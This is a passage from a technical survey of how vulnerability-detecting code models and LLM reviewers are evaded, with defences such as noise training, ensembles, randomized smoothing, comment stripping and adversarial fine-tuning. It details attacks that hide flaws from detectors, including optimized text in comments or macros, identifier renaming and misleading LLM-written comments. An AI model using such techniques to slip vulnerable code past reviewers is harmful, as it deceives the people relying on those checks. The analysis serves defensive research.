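This is essentially the method Mądry and colleagues used on pixels. It avoids the hardest part of searching over real names, which is turning the perturbed embedding back into a word.

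### Why noise is only a stand-in for rewriting

Adding the noise takes little computation because training already produces most of the gradients needed, and no tool has to rewrite or compile a program at every step. It still requires several extra passes through the model and access to the weights. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) cites both requirements as reasons that adversarial training is impractical for large code models.

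Adding noise to an identifier's embedding usually produces a vector that doesn't match any word in the vocabulary. An attacker who renames `len` to `n` replaces the embedding with another, which may be much further away than the noise bound allows. Training therefore covers many inputs that no real program could produce and may miss some that an attacker would use. The noise also leaves the number and order of the tokens unchanged, so it cannot simulate an inserted comment, a restructured loop or a split function.

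Chen and colleagues say they discard noise that would change the program's syntax or its data and control dependencies. Adding numbers to an embedding does not edit the program, so it is unclear what noise this check could reject. At most, the check can restrict which names receive noise.

### Better accuracy, but no attack

The researchers trained each model on two tasks at once. The first is to assign a vulnerability to one of 91 types, and the second is to rank lines by how likely they are to be vulnerable. The combined loss is

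$$L_{\text{joint}}=\lambda L_{\text{type}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{line}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mathrm{Var}(p_{\text{line}})-\mathrm{Entropy}(p_{\text{type}})}}$$

where the entropy is high when the model is unsure of the type, and the variance is that of the line predictions. Chen and colleagues write that this gives the line task priority when the model is unsure of the type. Their formula does the reverse, since λ rises with the entropy, and it never gives the type task less than half the weight.

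The table shows results on Big-Vul, the dataset used for LineVul in the previous section. The last two columns give the number of harmless lines a reviewer has to read before reaching the first vulnerable one.

| Model | Type F1, one task | Type F1, both tasks | Type F1, both tasks and noise | Harmless lines first, no noise | Harmless lines first, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 48.6% | 59.7% | 72.8% | 6.2 | 2.8 |
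| GraphCodeBERT | 51.9% | 62.6% | 73.9% | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| CodeT5 | 54.6% | 64.3% | 74.8% | 5.3 | 2.0 |

Noise raised the F1 score by 10 to 13 points beyond what joint training had achieved. Chen and colleagues describe their models as more robust and more resilient to obfuscation, but they tested them only on unaltered functions, so these large gains are in ordinary accuracy. The scores also don't show how often a model would miss a vulnerable function.

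They also chose the noise bound for its effect on ordinary accuracy. With CodeT5, a bound of 0.02 gave the best F1 score, and 0.05 lowered it to 71.1%. The best bound for resisting renaming could be larger. Big-Vul is another reason for doubt, because LineVul's scores on it depended heavily on indentation, and adding noise to names does not discourage that dependence.

### An earlier noise method under attack

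Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, had attacked models trained in a similar way. Their method, SPACE, also adds gradient-driven noise only to names. It gives every occurrence of a name the same noise, because otherwise one variable would look like several.

They trained GraphCodeBERT on the Devign functions, which they call Defects4J, and attacked the resulting models with two renaming attacks, MHM and ALERT. Both attacks use the model's probabilities to guide a search for new names. As in AdVul, the success rates cover all functions the model originally labelled correctly, so they include attacks that cause false alarms.

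| Training | Accuracy, no attack | MHM | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64.1% | 55.2% | 77.0% |
| Data augmentation | 63.5% | 56.2% | 75.9% |
| Gradient noise on all tokens | 64.5% | 52.4% | 73.5% |
| Random noise on names | 65.1% | 50.3% | 69.5% |
| Gradient noise on names (SPACE) | 66.1% | 44.3% | 65.9% |

SPACE lowered the success rates of both ALERT and MHM by about 11 points and slightly improved ordinary accuracy, while augmentation with real rewrites barely helped. Much of the benefit came from adding noise to identifier names. Random noise there achieved two thirds of the reduction for ALERT and a little under half for MHM, and using the gradient to choose the noise accounted for the rest.

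ALERT still succeeded against two thirds of the functions that the SPACE model had labelled correctly. Among all functions, including those mislabelled without an attack, the share that the model labelled correctly under attack rose from about 15% to 23%. That is a real improvement, but the model was still easy to mislead with new names, which is the edit SPACE is meant to counter. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) likewise found that models still relied too much on names after each of the mitigations it tested.

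### Strike's edits

Strike makes three kinds of structural edit to real code: inserting lines that don't affect the result, replacing a control structure with an equivalent one, and reordering independent statements. A language model proposes these edits for small blocks of the function, a parser discards those with invalid syntax, and the search keeps the versions that most reduce the detector's confidence in the correct label. If these edits don't change the detector's predicted label, Strike also renames variables and functions. The attacker needs the detector's confidence scores but not its weights.

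Duan and colleagues used the Strike attack on three detectors based on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5. Strike hid between 98.5% and 99.2% of the vulnerable functions that these detectors had flagged, but it needed many queries, averaging about 700 to 1,500 per function depending on the model.

The researchers then checked whether the rewritten programs still worked and still contained the flaw. They could compile and run both versions for about 88% of the functions they attacked. Over 98% of these functions behaved the same after rewriting, meaning that vulnerable code had the same category of run-time failure and harmless code produced the same output. This is better evidence than parsing or compiling the code would provide, though it covers only the inputs in the test programs.

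It is unclear whether Duan and colleagues' results are for artificial or real code. They say the functions come from Juliet, a suite of artificial C test programs, but their training set has 21,854 functions, exactly as many as the Devign training set that Rath and colleagues used, and the starting accuracies of 64% to 65% are typical of Devign. The execution check, though, could not have been run on Devign's functions, which come from large projects and have no test programs of their own. Duan and colleagues do not explain the match.

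### Fine-tuning on Strike's examples

To defend the detectors, Duan and colleagues split the test set in two. They attacked the first part and added one rewritten version of each function to the original training data. When an attack failed, they added the version that came closest to succeeding. They then fine-tuned the detectors on the combined data, a form of data augmentation that uses an attack to choose the added examples.

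The researchers also attacked the second part of the test set and tested the retrained detectors on only the versions that succeeded. They did the same with ALERT and CODA, an attack that combines renaming with structural edits borrowed from other functions. All scores in the table are accuracies.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Unaltered code | Strike's examples | CODA's examples | ALERT's examples |
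|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | Strike | 64.3% | 72.1% | 62.8% | 68.9% |
| CodeGPT | CODA | 63.3% | 62.2% | 58.9% | 67.7% |
| CodeGPT | ALERT | 63.3% | 58.5% | 53.0% | 58.1% |
| CodeT5 | Strike | 63.9% | 68.8% | 60.7% | 65.7% |
| CodeT5 | CODA | 63.3% | 45.8% | 53.3% | 48.1% |
| CodeT5 | ALERT | 63.2% | 46.6% | 40.8% | 58.9% |

After fine-tuning on Strike, CodeBERT reached 64.9% accuracy on Strike's examples. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed. CodeGPT's fell by about a point from 65.2%, and CodeT5's rose by a fraction of a point from 63.6%.

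CodeGPT did better on attacked code than on unaltered code because the attack sets contain only functions that the original detector had labelled correctly before the attack, which excludes many of the difficult ones. On these functions, the original detector scored 100% before the attack and, by construction, 0% after it. Fine-tuning raised the score on the attacked versions to 72.1%, but the detector still mislabelled about 28% of these old examples.

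Some of this recovery might occur after any retraining, because the examples exploit weaknesses of one set of weights. Retraining the detector on the original data from a different random start, then testing it on the same examples, would have shown how much. The table's other rows partly address this question. Fine-tuning on ALERT or CODA left CodeT5 below 50% on Strike's examples, while fine-tuning on Strike brought it to 68.8%, so the choice of training examples clearly mattered. A detector that flagged every function as vulnerable would score roughly 51% to 53%, judging by the mix of vulnerable and harmless functions that the original detectors had labelled correctly.

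Fine-tuning on Strike even protected against ALERT better than fine-tuning on ALERT did. Strike's examples also include renaming, and Strike succeeded far more often, so more of its training examples had fooled the detector. CodeT5's weak result on CODA's examples after training on ALERT, which only renames, fits Risse and Böhme's finding that models overfit to the rewrites they are trained on.

Duan and colleagues report Strike's original success rates separately for vulnerable and harmless functions, but not the scores after fine-tuning, so it is unclear how many of the hidden vulnerabilities the retrained detectors find.

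### Why fixed examples are not enough

Let D₀ be the original detector and D₁ the retrained one, and let a(x, D) be the version of function x that an attack finds when it searches against detector D. The two possible tests are:

$$\text{fixed examples: } D_1\big(a(x,D_0)\big)\qquad\qquad \text{new attack: } D_1\big(a(x,D_1)\big)$$

Duan and colleagues ran the first test, which is relevant to an attacker who has an old copy of the detector and cannot query the new one. But Strike needs only confidence scores, so an attacker who can get them from the retrained detector can run the search again. That attacker could also start with the old examples that still work. For the functions in the test, the fixed score is therefore the most the detector could achieve against such an attacker, and the true figure could be far lower.

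Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, measured this difference for a model that finds code matching a written query. Their attack renames identifiers to make irrelevant code look like a match. Against the original model, it raised the similarity score by an average of 39.9 points on a 100-point scale. After the model was fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary and attacked code, the same examples raised the score by only 4.0 points, but a fresh attack on the fine-tuned model raised it by 34.7 points.

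A second version, fine-tuned only for robustness, limited the new attack's effect to 7.1 points, but the share of searches with a correct result among the first five fell from 88.0% to 42.6%. Code search is a different task, and this attacker could use the model's gradients, so the numbers do not apply to Strike. They still show that a model can resist almost all the old examples and remain nearly as easy to attack as before.

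A stronger test of Strike's defence would rerun all three attacks on the retrained detectors, with at least the original number of queries, as a 2026 experiment did with a fine-tuned language model. It would measure how often a detector withstands all three attacks, including on functions that the earlier attacks had failed to hide, and report the false-positive rate. Adding an attack not used in training, such as *HogVul* (2026), which searches over names and syntax together, would show whether the protection extends beyond Strike's own examples.

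## Ensembles that vote across models or rewritten copies

An ensemble combines several predictions, so a rewrite has to mislead most of them at once. The predictions can come from different models reading the same function or from one model reading several rewritten copies of it. A vote among models helps only if they miss different vulnerabilities, and models trained on the same data often share weaknesses. Hort and colleagues tried both designs, and neither improved accuracy. They also found that 23 of 39 published rewrites change what a program does. ENBECOME, a 2026 method that votes across 100 renamed copies, cut the average success rate of three attacks from 42% to 10%. It also calculates how many names an attacker can change without affecting the answer, but that number averages below two per function, and the proof does not exactly match the method.

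### When a vote helps

Suppose an attacker can hide 30% of vulnerable functions from each of three detectors, and each detector also flags 10% of harmless functions. If the misses are independent, a majority vote fails when two or three detectors miss the same function:

$$3\times 0.3^2\times 0.7+0.3^3=0.216$$

The vote lowers evasion from 30% to 21.6% if the three detectors' misses are independent, but evasion stays at 30% if they all miss the same functions. A team could instead act on any single alarm. The attacker then has to fool all three detectors, which happens 2.7% of the time if the misses are independent, but the false-positive rate rises from 10% to 27.1%.

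*Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) uses a rule between these two. One language model reads the source code, another the syntax tree and a third the control flow graph. The ensemble flags a function if the source-code model does, or if both of the others do. The table applies all these rules to the same example. In the "half shared" column, all three detectors miss the same 15% of the functions, and their remaining misses are independent.

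| Rule for raising an alarm | Missed, independent | Missed, half shared | Missed, all shared | False alarms, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Any two of three | 21.6% | 22.0% | 30% | 2.8% |
| One chosen detector, or both others | 15.3% | 19.8% | 30% | 10.9% |
| Any one of three | 2.7% | 15.5% | 30% | 27.1% |

When detectors share half their misses, the majority vote barely changes, but flagging code whenever any detector raises an alarm loses much of its advantage. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of language models that judge other models' answers, likewise found that both the pattern of shared errors and their overall correlation matter.

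Voting raises the error rate when each detector is wrong more than half the time. If three independent detectors each miss 60% of an attacker's functions, a majority vote misses 64.8%. Strong attacks exceed that level. Strike, for example, hid over 98% of the vulnerabilities that its target detectors had found.

Adding more voters has limited value too. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among N models, each correct with probability p, when the average correlation between any two is ρ:

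$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)$$

The variance shrinks towards zero as N grows if ρ = 0. But at ρ = 0.3, 100 models give the same variance as about 3.3 independent ones, and adding more models barely reduces it further.

These calculations also treat each miss as chance, but an attacker can keep trying. With ten independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, an attacker has a 97% chance of evading a single detector at least once. Against the majority vote, where each attempt has a 21.6% chance of success, the overall chance is still 91%.

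### Why detectors make the same mistakes

Models trained on the same data can learn the same accidental clues. On Big-Vul, for example, LineVul and UniXcoder both relied on indentation, so a vote between them would have offered little protection against an attacker who changed the indentation. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models with overlapping training data cannot be fully independent, though its experiments showed that committees of different models can still be useful.

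Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models, even from different developers.

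That measure does not carry over directly to vulnerability detection, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. The relevant measure there is how often both models are wrong about the same function. *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2022) reports a somewhat encouraging result, that nine detectors trained on the Devign data all gave the same label to only 7% of the test functions.

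Much of this disagreement may be noise. Retraining a detector from a different random start changed its prediction for about 35% of the test functions on average. A vote can average out such noise but still leave a weakness that all the models share. The detectors also relied on overlapping evidence, since any two shared between 3.4 and 6.9 of their ten most influential lines. The flaws that every detector missed were application-specific, and the researchers suspect that the training data contained too few examples of them.

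Shared errors can also be false alarms. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 language-model agents, including some assigned to challenge the finding, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

It is less clear how often a rewrite made for one code model works on another. In 2019, *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* found no significant evidence of such transfer between models trained on the same dataset. Sun and colleagues have since found rewrites that transfer between language models, including commercial ones. ZigZag trains its two classifiers to disagree in an attempt to make them diverse, but the attacks above would still exploit whatever the classifiers had in common.

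### Votes among different detectors

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, fine-tuned five language models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. On Devign, where nearly half the functions are vulnerable, the best single model had an F1 score of 61.1%. Stacking, which trains a small additional model to combine the five predictions, raised the score to 63.2%.

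On the ReVeal dataset, where only about a tenth of the functions are vulnerable, stacking scored 32.7%, lower than any individual model. The researchers also tried bagging, which trains five copies of one model on different random samples of the data and lets them vote. Bagging lowered recall for all five models, probably because each model had already missed more than two thirds of the vulnerable functions, so a majority was even less likely to find them.

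Only boosting helped on ReVeal. It trains the copies one after another and gives more weight to examples that earlier copies got wrong. Recall for the largest model, StarCoder2, rose from 31.1% to 43.0%, while precision fell from 40.5% to 37.8%. These experiments used unaltered code, so they measure ordinary accuracy, not resistance to an attacker.

The rule for combining votes can matter more than the number of voters. In *MultiVer* (2026), a weighted vote among language-model agents found 37.7% of the vulnerabilities but also flagged 35.3% of the harmless code, which is hardly better than flagging code at random. Each sample cost $0.46 and took 55 seconds, which is too slow to check every change automatically.

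Tests of ensembles on rewritten code are rarer. In one, a majority vote of three graph-based detectors lowered NatGVD's evasion rate, but Rath and colleagues found that it raised more than 1.5 times as many false alarms as one of its members alone. *Cross-Corpus Evaluation of Generalizable Vulnerability Detection in IoT Firmware* (2026) reports that renaming identifiers lowered an ensemble's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing, from 0.73 to 0.63. The ensemble therefore still depended somewhat on names, although a single detector might have lost more.

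### Most of the published rewrites were faulty

A vote among rewritten copies needs rewrites that leave the program's behaviour unchanged, and Hort and colleagues had trouble finding them. Of the 28 publications in their survey, 19 shared their code. The researchers kept the four, including Risse and Böhme's, that worked on C or C++ and offered more than one rewrite.

These four supplied 39 rewrites that the researchers could apply to the Devign functions. For each rewrite, the researchers checked up to 20 altered functions by hand and rejected the rewrite if any function behaved differently from the original. They rejected 23 and kept 16.

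Some errors came from unusual code. One rewrite moved the declaration of a counter into a `for` loop, although a later loop still used the counter. A renaming tool was not designed to handle functions that contain assembly code. The original developers had also written many of the rewrites for other purposes, such as disguising who wrote a program.

One faulty function was enough to reject a rewrite, so the result does not mean that 59% of rewritten programs are faulty. The other 16 rewrites are not necessarily safe, because a rewrite that passes 20 checks could still fail on up to about 14% of functions. Even renaming can break code. When Sun and colleagues replaced identifiers in functions that had compiled before, about 9% no longer compiled.

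### Three ways to combine the predictions

Hort and colleagues then tested whether the 16 remaining rewrites could improve detection. They used VulBERTa and PLBART, both already fine-tuned on Devign, and the 2,732 functions in Devign's test set. On average, 6.3 of the rewrites could be applied to each function.

The predictions were combined in three ways. Majority voting counts the predicted labels and breaks ties by a fixed rule. Averaging uses the probabilities, so a confident prediction counts for more than a doubtful one. Weighting gives each model and each kind of rewrite its own weight, chosen to maximise accuracy on separate validation data.

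The table gives the better result where the researchers tried two versions of a strategy. Without an ensemble, VulBERTa's accuracy was 64.7% and PLBART's was 61.8%.

| Predictions combined | Majority vote | Average | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulBERTa, rewritten copies | 51.4% | 52.5% | 52.3% |
| PLBART, rewritten copies | 48.1% | 50.8% | 59.2% |
| Both models, original function only | 58.9% | 62.5% | 61.8% |
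| Both models, rewritten copies | 52.1% | 52.1% | 60.6% |

No ensemble beat VulBERTa on its own. The best one averaged the two models' predictions and used no rewrites. Most votes that used rewrites scored below 54%, roughly what a detector would get by labelling every function harmless.

This is partly because the rewrites changed 49% of the predictions, about equally in both directions. If half of a model's answers change regardless of whether they were right, its accuracy falls to about 50%, and voting over such answers mostly adds noise. But Risse and Böhme found a far smaller accuracy loss, averaging 2.5 points across six models that included these two. Differences in how the tools prepared the code for the models may have contributed.

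The weighted results are also surprisingly poor. Giving all the weight to VulBERTa's prediction for the original function would have reproduced its 64.7%, so the procedure failed to find weights that matched even this baseline on the test set. This is possibly because accuracy changes in steps, which gives many optimisation methods no indication of how to adjust the weights. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence against voting over copies in general, and it did not include an attacker.

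### What a faulty rewrite does to training

The faulty rewrites are a more serious problem for robust training, because it gives each rewritten function the label of the original. Suppose a developer fixes `read_tag` by returning early if `len > 16`. A rewrite that swaps the two sides without reversing the `>` produces `16 > len`. The function now rejects short inputs and lets long ones overrun the array, but it is still labeled "harmless", so a detector trained on it learns to classify this flaw as safe.

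How often this happens depends on the tool. Tigress's rewrites passed a manual check in the ZigZag experiment, but a developer who reuses rewrites from several repositories without checking them has no such assurance.

Adversarial training can make the problem worse. If a rewrite removes the flaw, a detector that really recognised the flaw would classify the new version as harmless. That would count as a large error because the code is still labelled "vulnerable". A search for the highest loss would therefore pick this faulty rewrite, whereas data augmentation would pick it only by chance. Training on it would push the detector towards the wrong answer, and this effect would be stronger for better detectors.

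Faulty rewrites also distort tests. If an attack removes the flaw and the detector then labels the function safe, the detector is correct, but the experimenter counts the result as a successful evasion.

### ENBECOME's vote over renamed copies

ENBECOME, from *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, avoids most of these difficulties by changing only names and leaving the model's training unchanged. It makes 100 copies of each function it receives. In each copy it picks 90% of the identifiers at random and inserts, replaces or deletes random characters in them, changing every occurrence of a name in the same way. The variable `len` might become `leQn` in one copy and `ln` in another. The detector labels all 100 copies, and ENBECOME returns the majority label.

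The method is based on the idea that the names an attacker chooses work because of their exact spelling. Han, Song and colleagues, who developed it, found that most slightly altered copies of an attacked function got the correct label again.

They tested CodeBERT on defect detection against MHM, ALERT and CODA, and compared ENBECOME with SPACE and another training method, RoPGen.

| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | MHM | ALERT | CODA |
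|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 36.1% | 46.8% | 44.4% |
| RoPGen | 63.4% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 23.3% |
| SPACE | 64.2% | 23.4% | 29.9% | 28.6% |
| ENBECOME | 62.2% | 8.8% | 8.7% | 11.7% |

ENBECOME had the lowest attack success rate in every case, and accuracy rose by 0.29 points, although the paper's abstract reports this as a drop. Using 1,000 copies instead of 100 brought no further improvement. Checking a function took 0.72 seconds, about 50 times as long as with SPACE, but preparation took only 22 minutes, compared with 39 hours of training for RoPGen.

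The attacks' low success rates are less impressive given the detector's accuracy on unmodified code. If these rates cover only functions that CodeBERT had labelled correctly, as is usual, the share of all functions it labelled correctly under attack rose from about 36% to 56%. Labelling every function in Devign harmless would score about 54%. The method also reduced ALERT's success rate against two larger language models, StarCoder and CodeLlama, from 87% and 69% to about 30%, but their accuracy was only 50% and 48% to begin with. The success rates also combine attacks that hide vulnerabilities with attacks that cause false alarms.

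The researchers do not say whether they reran the attacks on the defended detector. If they only reused names chosen to fool the original model, the test resembles the one with Strike's fixed examples. An attacker who could query ENBECOME might use the share of votes as a score to search for names that still fool it after small spelling changes.

### How far the guarantee reaches

ENBECOME adapts randomised smoothing, a method from image classification that labels many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority. According to *RRISE* (2026), smoothing guarantees the answer against any change within a certain radius, however the attacker finds it, whereas ordinary defences can fail against adaptive attacks. For images, the radius is

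$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. The more firmly the copies agree, the larger the change that the answer can withstand.

For code, the radius is a number of identifiers. Let h be the number of names in a function, k the number left unedited in each copy, and r the number that the attacker changes. The answer is safe if

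$$\underline{p}-\beta\,\overline{p}>0.5,\qquad \beta=1-\binom{h-r}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}$$

p̲ and p̄ are the lower and upper confidence limits for the probability that a copy gets the correct label, and β is the probability that the unedited names include at least one that the attacker changed. The radius is the largest r that satisfies the condition.

For example, suppose a function has six names and each copy leaves one of them unedited. If all 100 copies get the correct label, the lower limit is about 93% and the upper limit is almost 100%. When the attacker changes two names, β is 2/6, and 93% minus 33% leaves 60%, which is above 50%, so the guarantee holds. Changing a third name leaves only 43%, and the guarantee no longer applies. As long as each copy leaves at least one name unedited, the radius cannot reach half the names.

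On the defect-detection data, the average radius was 1.63 names, in functions that averaged 6.55 names. An attack that renames three variables is therefore usually outside the guarantee, although it may still fail. An attacker can rename every variable in a function with almost no effort.

Even within the radius, the proof does not fully match the method. It assumes that once the attacker's names are among those edited, the edited copies of the original and attacked functions are identical. But ENBECOME changes only some of the characters in those names, so `len` and an attacker's substitute for it usually still differ after editing. The assumption would hold if ENBECOME replaced the names with a blank. Blanking out every name would make renaming harmless, but the detector would lose any useful information in the names.

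The guarantee also covers only changes to identifier names. An attacker can add a comment, insert unreachable code or restructure a loop without changing any identifier. ENBECOME did resist CODA, which makes structural edits, but that result is experimental, and no guaranteed radius covers those edits.

Finally, ENBECOME calculates a radius only when the majority label is correct, which excludes nearly 38% of the test functions. This requires the true label, which a team checking new code does not have. The team could calculate a radius for whatever label won the vote, but that radius would show only that the label is stable. A vulnerable function that the detector labels harmless in all 100 copies would get the largest possible radius.

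## A hardened language-model detector attacked again, 2026

Sun, Oprea and Wong fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of an attack that used five kinds of edit, then built a new attack against the hardened model. The experiment with Strike had not included this second step. Before the training, comments hid 42.0% of the vulnerabilities the model could find. Afterwards they hid 0.2%, but the success rate of renaming rose from 43.5% to 89.6%. Out of 5,000 vulnerable functions, the hardened model found 48 under every edit, up from 2, but it found 316 fewer in unaltered code. Two simpler defences, stripping out comments and voting over renamed copies, also left the attacker other ways to evade detection.

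### Five edits and complete resistance

The benchmark contains 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions, 3,000 from PrimeVul and 1,000 each from Big-Vul and DiverseVul. Six language models serve as detectors. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini are from OpenAI, and the other four have public weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, StarCoder2-15B and CodeAstra, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to find vulnerabilities.

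The attack puts a short piece of optimised text where it has no effect on the program. The text can replace a variable's name, or sit in a comment, an unused macro, a block disabled by a preprocessor setting, or an unreachable branch. A gradient-guided search picks the text that pushes a model furthest towards the answer "benign", averaged over ten functions. The attacker then reuses the same text in all other functions.

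The table gives the attack success rates for text optimised against a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and then used unchanged on the six detectors.

| Detector | Renaming | Comment | Disabled block | Unused macro | Unreachable branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 10.6% | 18.3% | 28.1% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.1% | 65.5% | 71.6% | 42.4% | 19.1% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 1.3% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 86.8% | 1.6% |
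| CodeAstra | 4.7% | 78.6% | 42.6% | 75.5% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7% | 64.5% | 99.0% | 96.3% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26.9% | 91.5% | 98.8% | 85.8% | 63.2% |

Here too, an average would mislead. StarCoder2's is only 19%, but an attacker who tries the unused macro hides 87% of the vulnerabilities. Complete resistance counts only the vulnerabilities that survive everything:

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\big|\bigcap_k \mathrm{Resist}(A_k)\big|}{|\mathrm{TP}_{\mathrm{clean}}|}$$

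TP_clean is the set of vulnerable functions the detector finds in unaltered code, and Resist(A_k) is the subset it still finds after edit k. The result is one minus the worst-case miss rate from the discussion of ZigZag.

Complete resistance is 56% for GPT-5-mini and at most about 13% for the other five. The edits tend to hide the same functions. If they had worked independently, GPT-5-mini's complete resistance would have been about 34%. When Sun and colleagues optimised the text against CodeAstra, it kept only 4 of its 3,454 detections, or 0.12%.

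GPT-5-mini's 56% is an upper limit, because the researchers did not have the model's weights and so could not optimise text against it. Attacks can succeed far more often with direct access. Against Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, renaming succeeded 26.9% of the time with text taken from the smaller Qwen model and 92.6% of the time with text optimised for the 32B model itself.

A detector's results on unaltered code would not have predicted this ranking. CodeAstra finds 69% of the vulnerabilities in unaltered code and GPT-5-mini finds 74%, but under attack one misses nearly all of those and the other still finds more than half. *SoK* (2025) likewise found little correlation between accuracy on unaltered code and robustness.

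### Stripping comments and preprocessor lines

The simplest defence deletes comments and preprocessor lines before the detector receives the function. Attacks through comments, disabled blocks and unused macros then never succeeded, because the attacker's text didn't reach the model. Renaming and unreachable branches still work. With text optimised against CodeAstra, renaming hid 85.4% of the vulnerabilities and unreachable branches hid 97.5%, so an attacker loses little by giving up the other three methods. Sun and colleagues decided against also removing unreachable code, because a tool without access to the rest of the program can delete code that does run.

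Stripping also changed the models' answers on code that nobody had attacked. Of the 5,000 vulnerable functions, Llama found 1,685 instead of 1,552, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B found 1,179 instead of 1,121, and CodeAstra found three more than before. Sun and colleagues treat this drift as a drawback, and it does show that the models respond to text unrelated to the flaw. But it looks more like a modest benefit in their own test on 500 harmless functions, where Qwen's false-positive rate fell from 11.0% to 9.6% and CodeAstra's from 70.0% to 63.4%. Of these three models, only Llama flagged more harmless code than before, 18.0% instead of 16.8%.

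These averages do not reflect a risk from preprocessor lines that decide which code goes into a particular build. If the length check in `read_tag` exists only in some builds, and the stripping tool deletes the condition but keeps the check, the function looks safe in every build.

An attacker can also write a readable comment that gives a false reason why the code is safe. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) had a language model write such comments and revise them for up to five rounds using the detector's explanations. The comments hid 91% to 100% of one class of flaw from four detectors, whereas a single fixed comment hid 3% to 17%.

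Telling the detectors to distrust comments barely helped three of the four. The attack success rate fell only from 97.4% to 93.9% on OpenVul and rose slightly on VulnLLM-R. A stronger defence first analyses the code without comments in a separate call, then passes the result to the detector. This stopped every attack on VulnLLM-R. It did little for VulTrial, a system of debating agents, where 96.2% of attacks still succeeded because the later agents could overturn the first analysis.

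Wu and Nita-Rotaru got their best results from a second language model that deletes any comment it cannot verify from the code. Fewer than 3% of the attacks got through. However, they tested this filter only on comments written before it existed, which can make a large difference. In the separate analysis, the old comments had an 18.3% success rate for OpenVul, which rose to 49.6% once the attacker could revise them. The filter also processes the attacker's text, so an attacker could write comments to mislead it.

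Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, advises against stripping comments, arguing that weaker models need the context. The test used 100 short vulnerable programs with fixed misleading comments. With the comments stripped, detection rose from 94.0% to 96.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 91.9% to 95.9% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 93.0% to 89.0% for DeepSeek Chat.

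That is weak evidence for the advice. DeepSeek had also found 89.0% of the flaws in versions of the programs that never had comments, and the four-point difference is not statistically significant. The gains are also doubtful because the stripping test appears to give extra weight to 30 programs that were easier than the rest. On the versions without comments, Opus found 95.0% and GPT-5.2 found 93.0%, about one point more than with the misleading comments. Thornton did not measure false positives.

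### Voting over renamed copies

Stripping cannot help against renaming, so Sun and colleagues also tried a small version of the vote that ENBECOME takes over 100 copies. They made five copies of each function, replaced up to two randomly chosen names in each copy with random ones, and took the majority label. Against names optimised for each target, the results were:

| Detector | Attack success without the vote | With the vote |
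|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.6% |
| CodeAstra | 85.4% | 82.7% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 16.3% | 14.6% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the optimised names are hard to dislodge with small random changes. There is a simpler explanation, which is that most copies still contain the attacker's name. Suppose a function has six names and each copy replaces two of them. A copy then loses the attacker's name with probability 1/3, and at least three of the five copies have to lose it to change the majority:

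$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\Big(\tfrac13\Big)^{j}\Big(\tfrac23\Big)^{5-j}=\frac{51}{243}\approx 0.21$$

Even if removing the name always restored the right answer, the vote would undo only about a fifth of the attacks. Llama's drop from 43.5% to 34.6% is also about a fifth. ENBECOME alters 90% of the names in every copy, so this experiment is weak evidence about whether a vote of that kind would work on a language model.

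The attacker in this test also kept the old names, so the figures are the most favourable ones for the defence.

### Fine-tuning, then a new attack

For the third defence, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training data contained unedited vulnerable functions, versions of them with each of the five edits, and 500 harmless functions. The optimised text in the edited versions came from the earlier attack on the original model. This is another case of data augmentation, although the researchers call it adversarial fine-tuning.

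They then ran the search again against the fine-tuned model, from a different random start. The two columns on the right show the published rates converted to numbers of functions.

| Edit | Attack success before | Attack success after | Still found before, of 5,000 | Still found after, of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1,552 | 1,236 |
| Renaming | 43.5% | 89.6% | 877 | 129 |
| Comment | 42.0% | 0.2% | 900 | 1,234 |
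| Disabled block | 99.0% | 0.0% | 15 | 1,236 |
| Unused macro | 65.5% | 16.9% | 536 | 1,027 |
| Unreachable branch | 86.7% | 68.2% | 207 | 393 |
| Any of the five | 99.9% | 96.1% | 2 | 48 |

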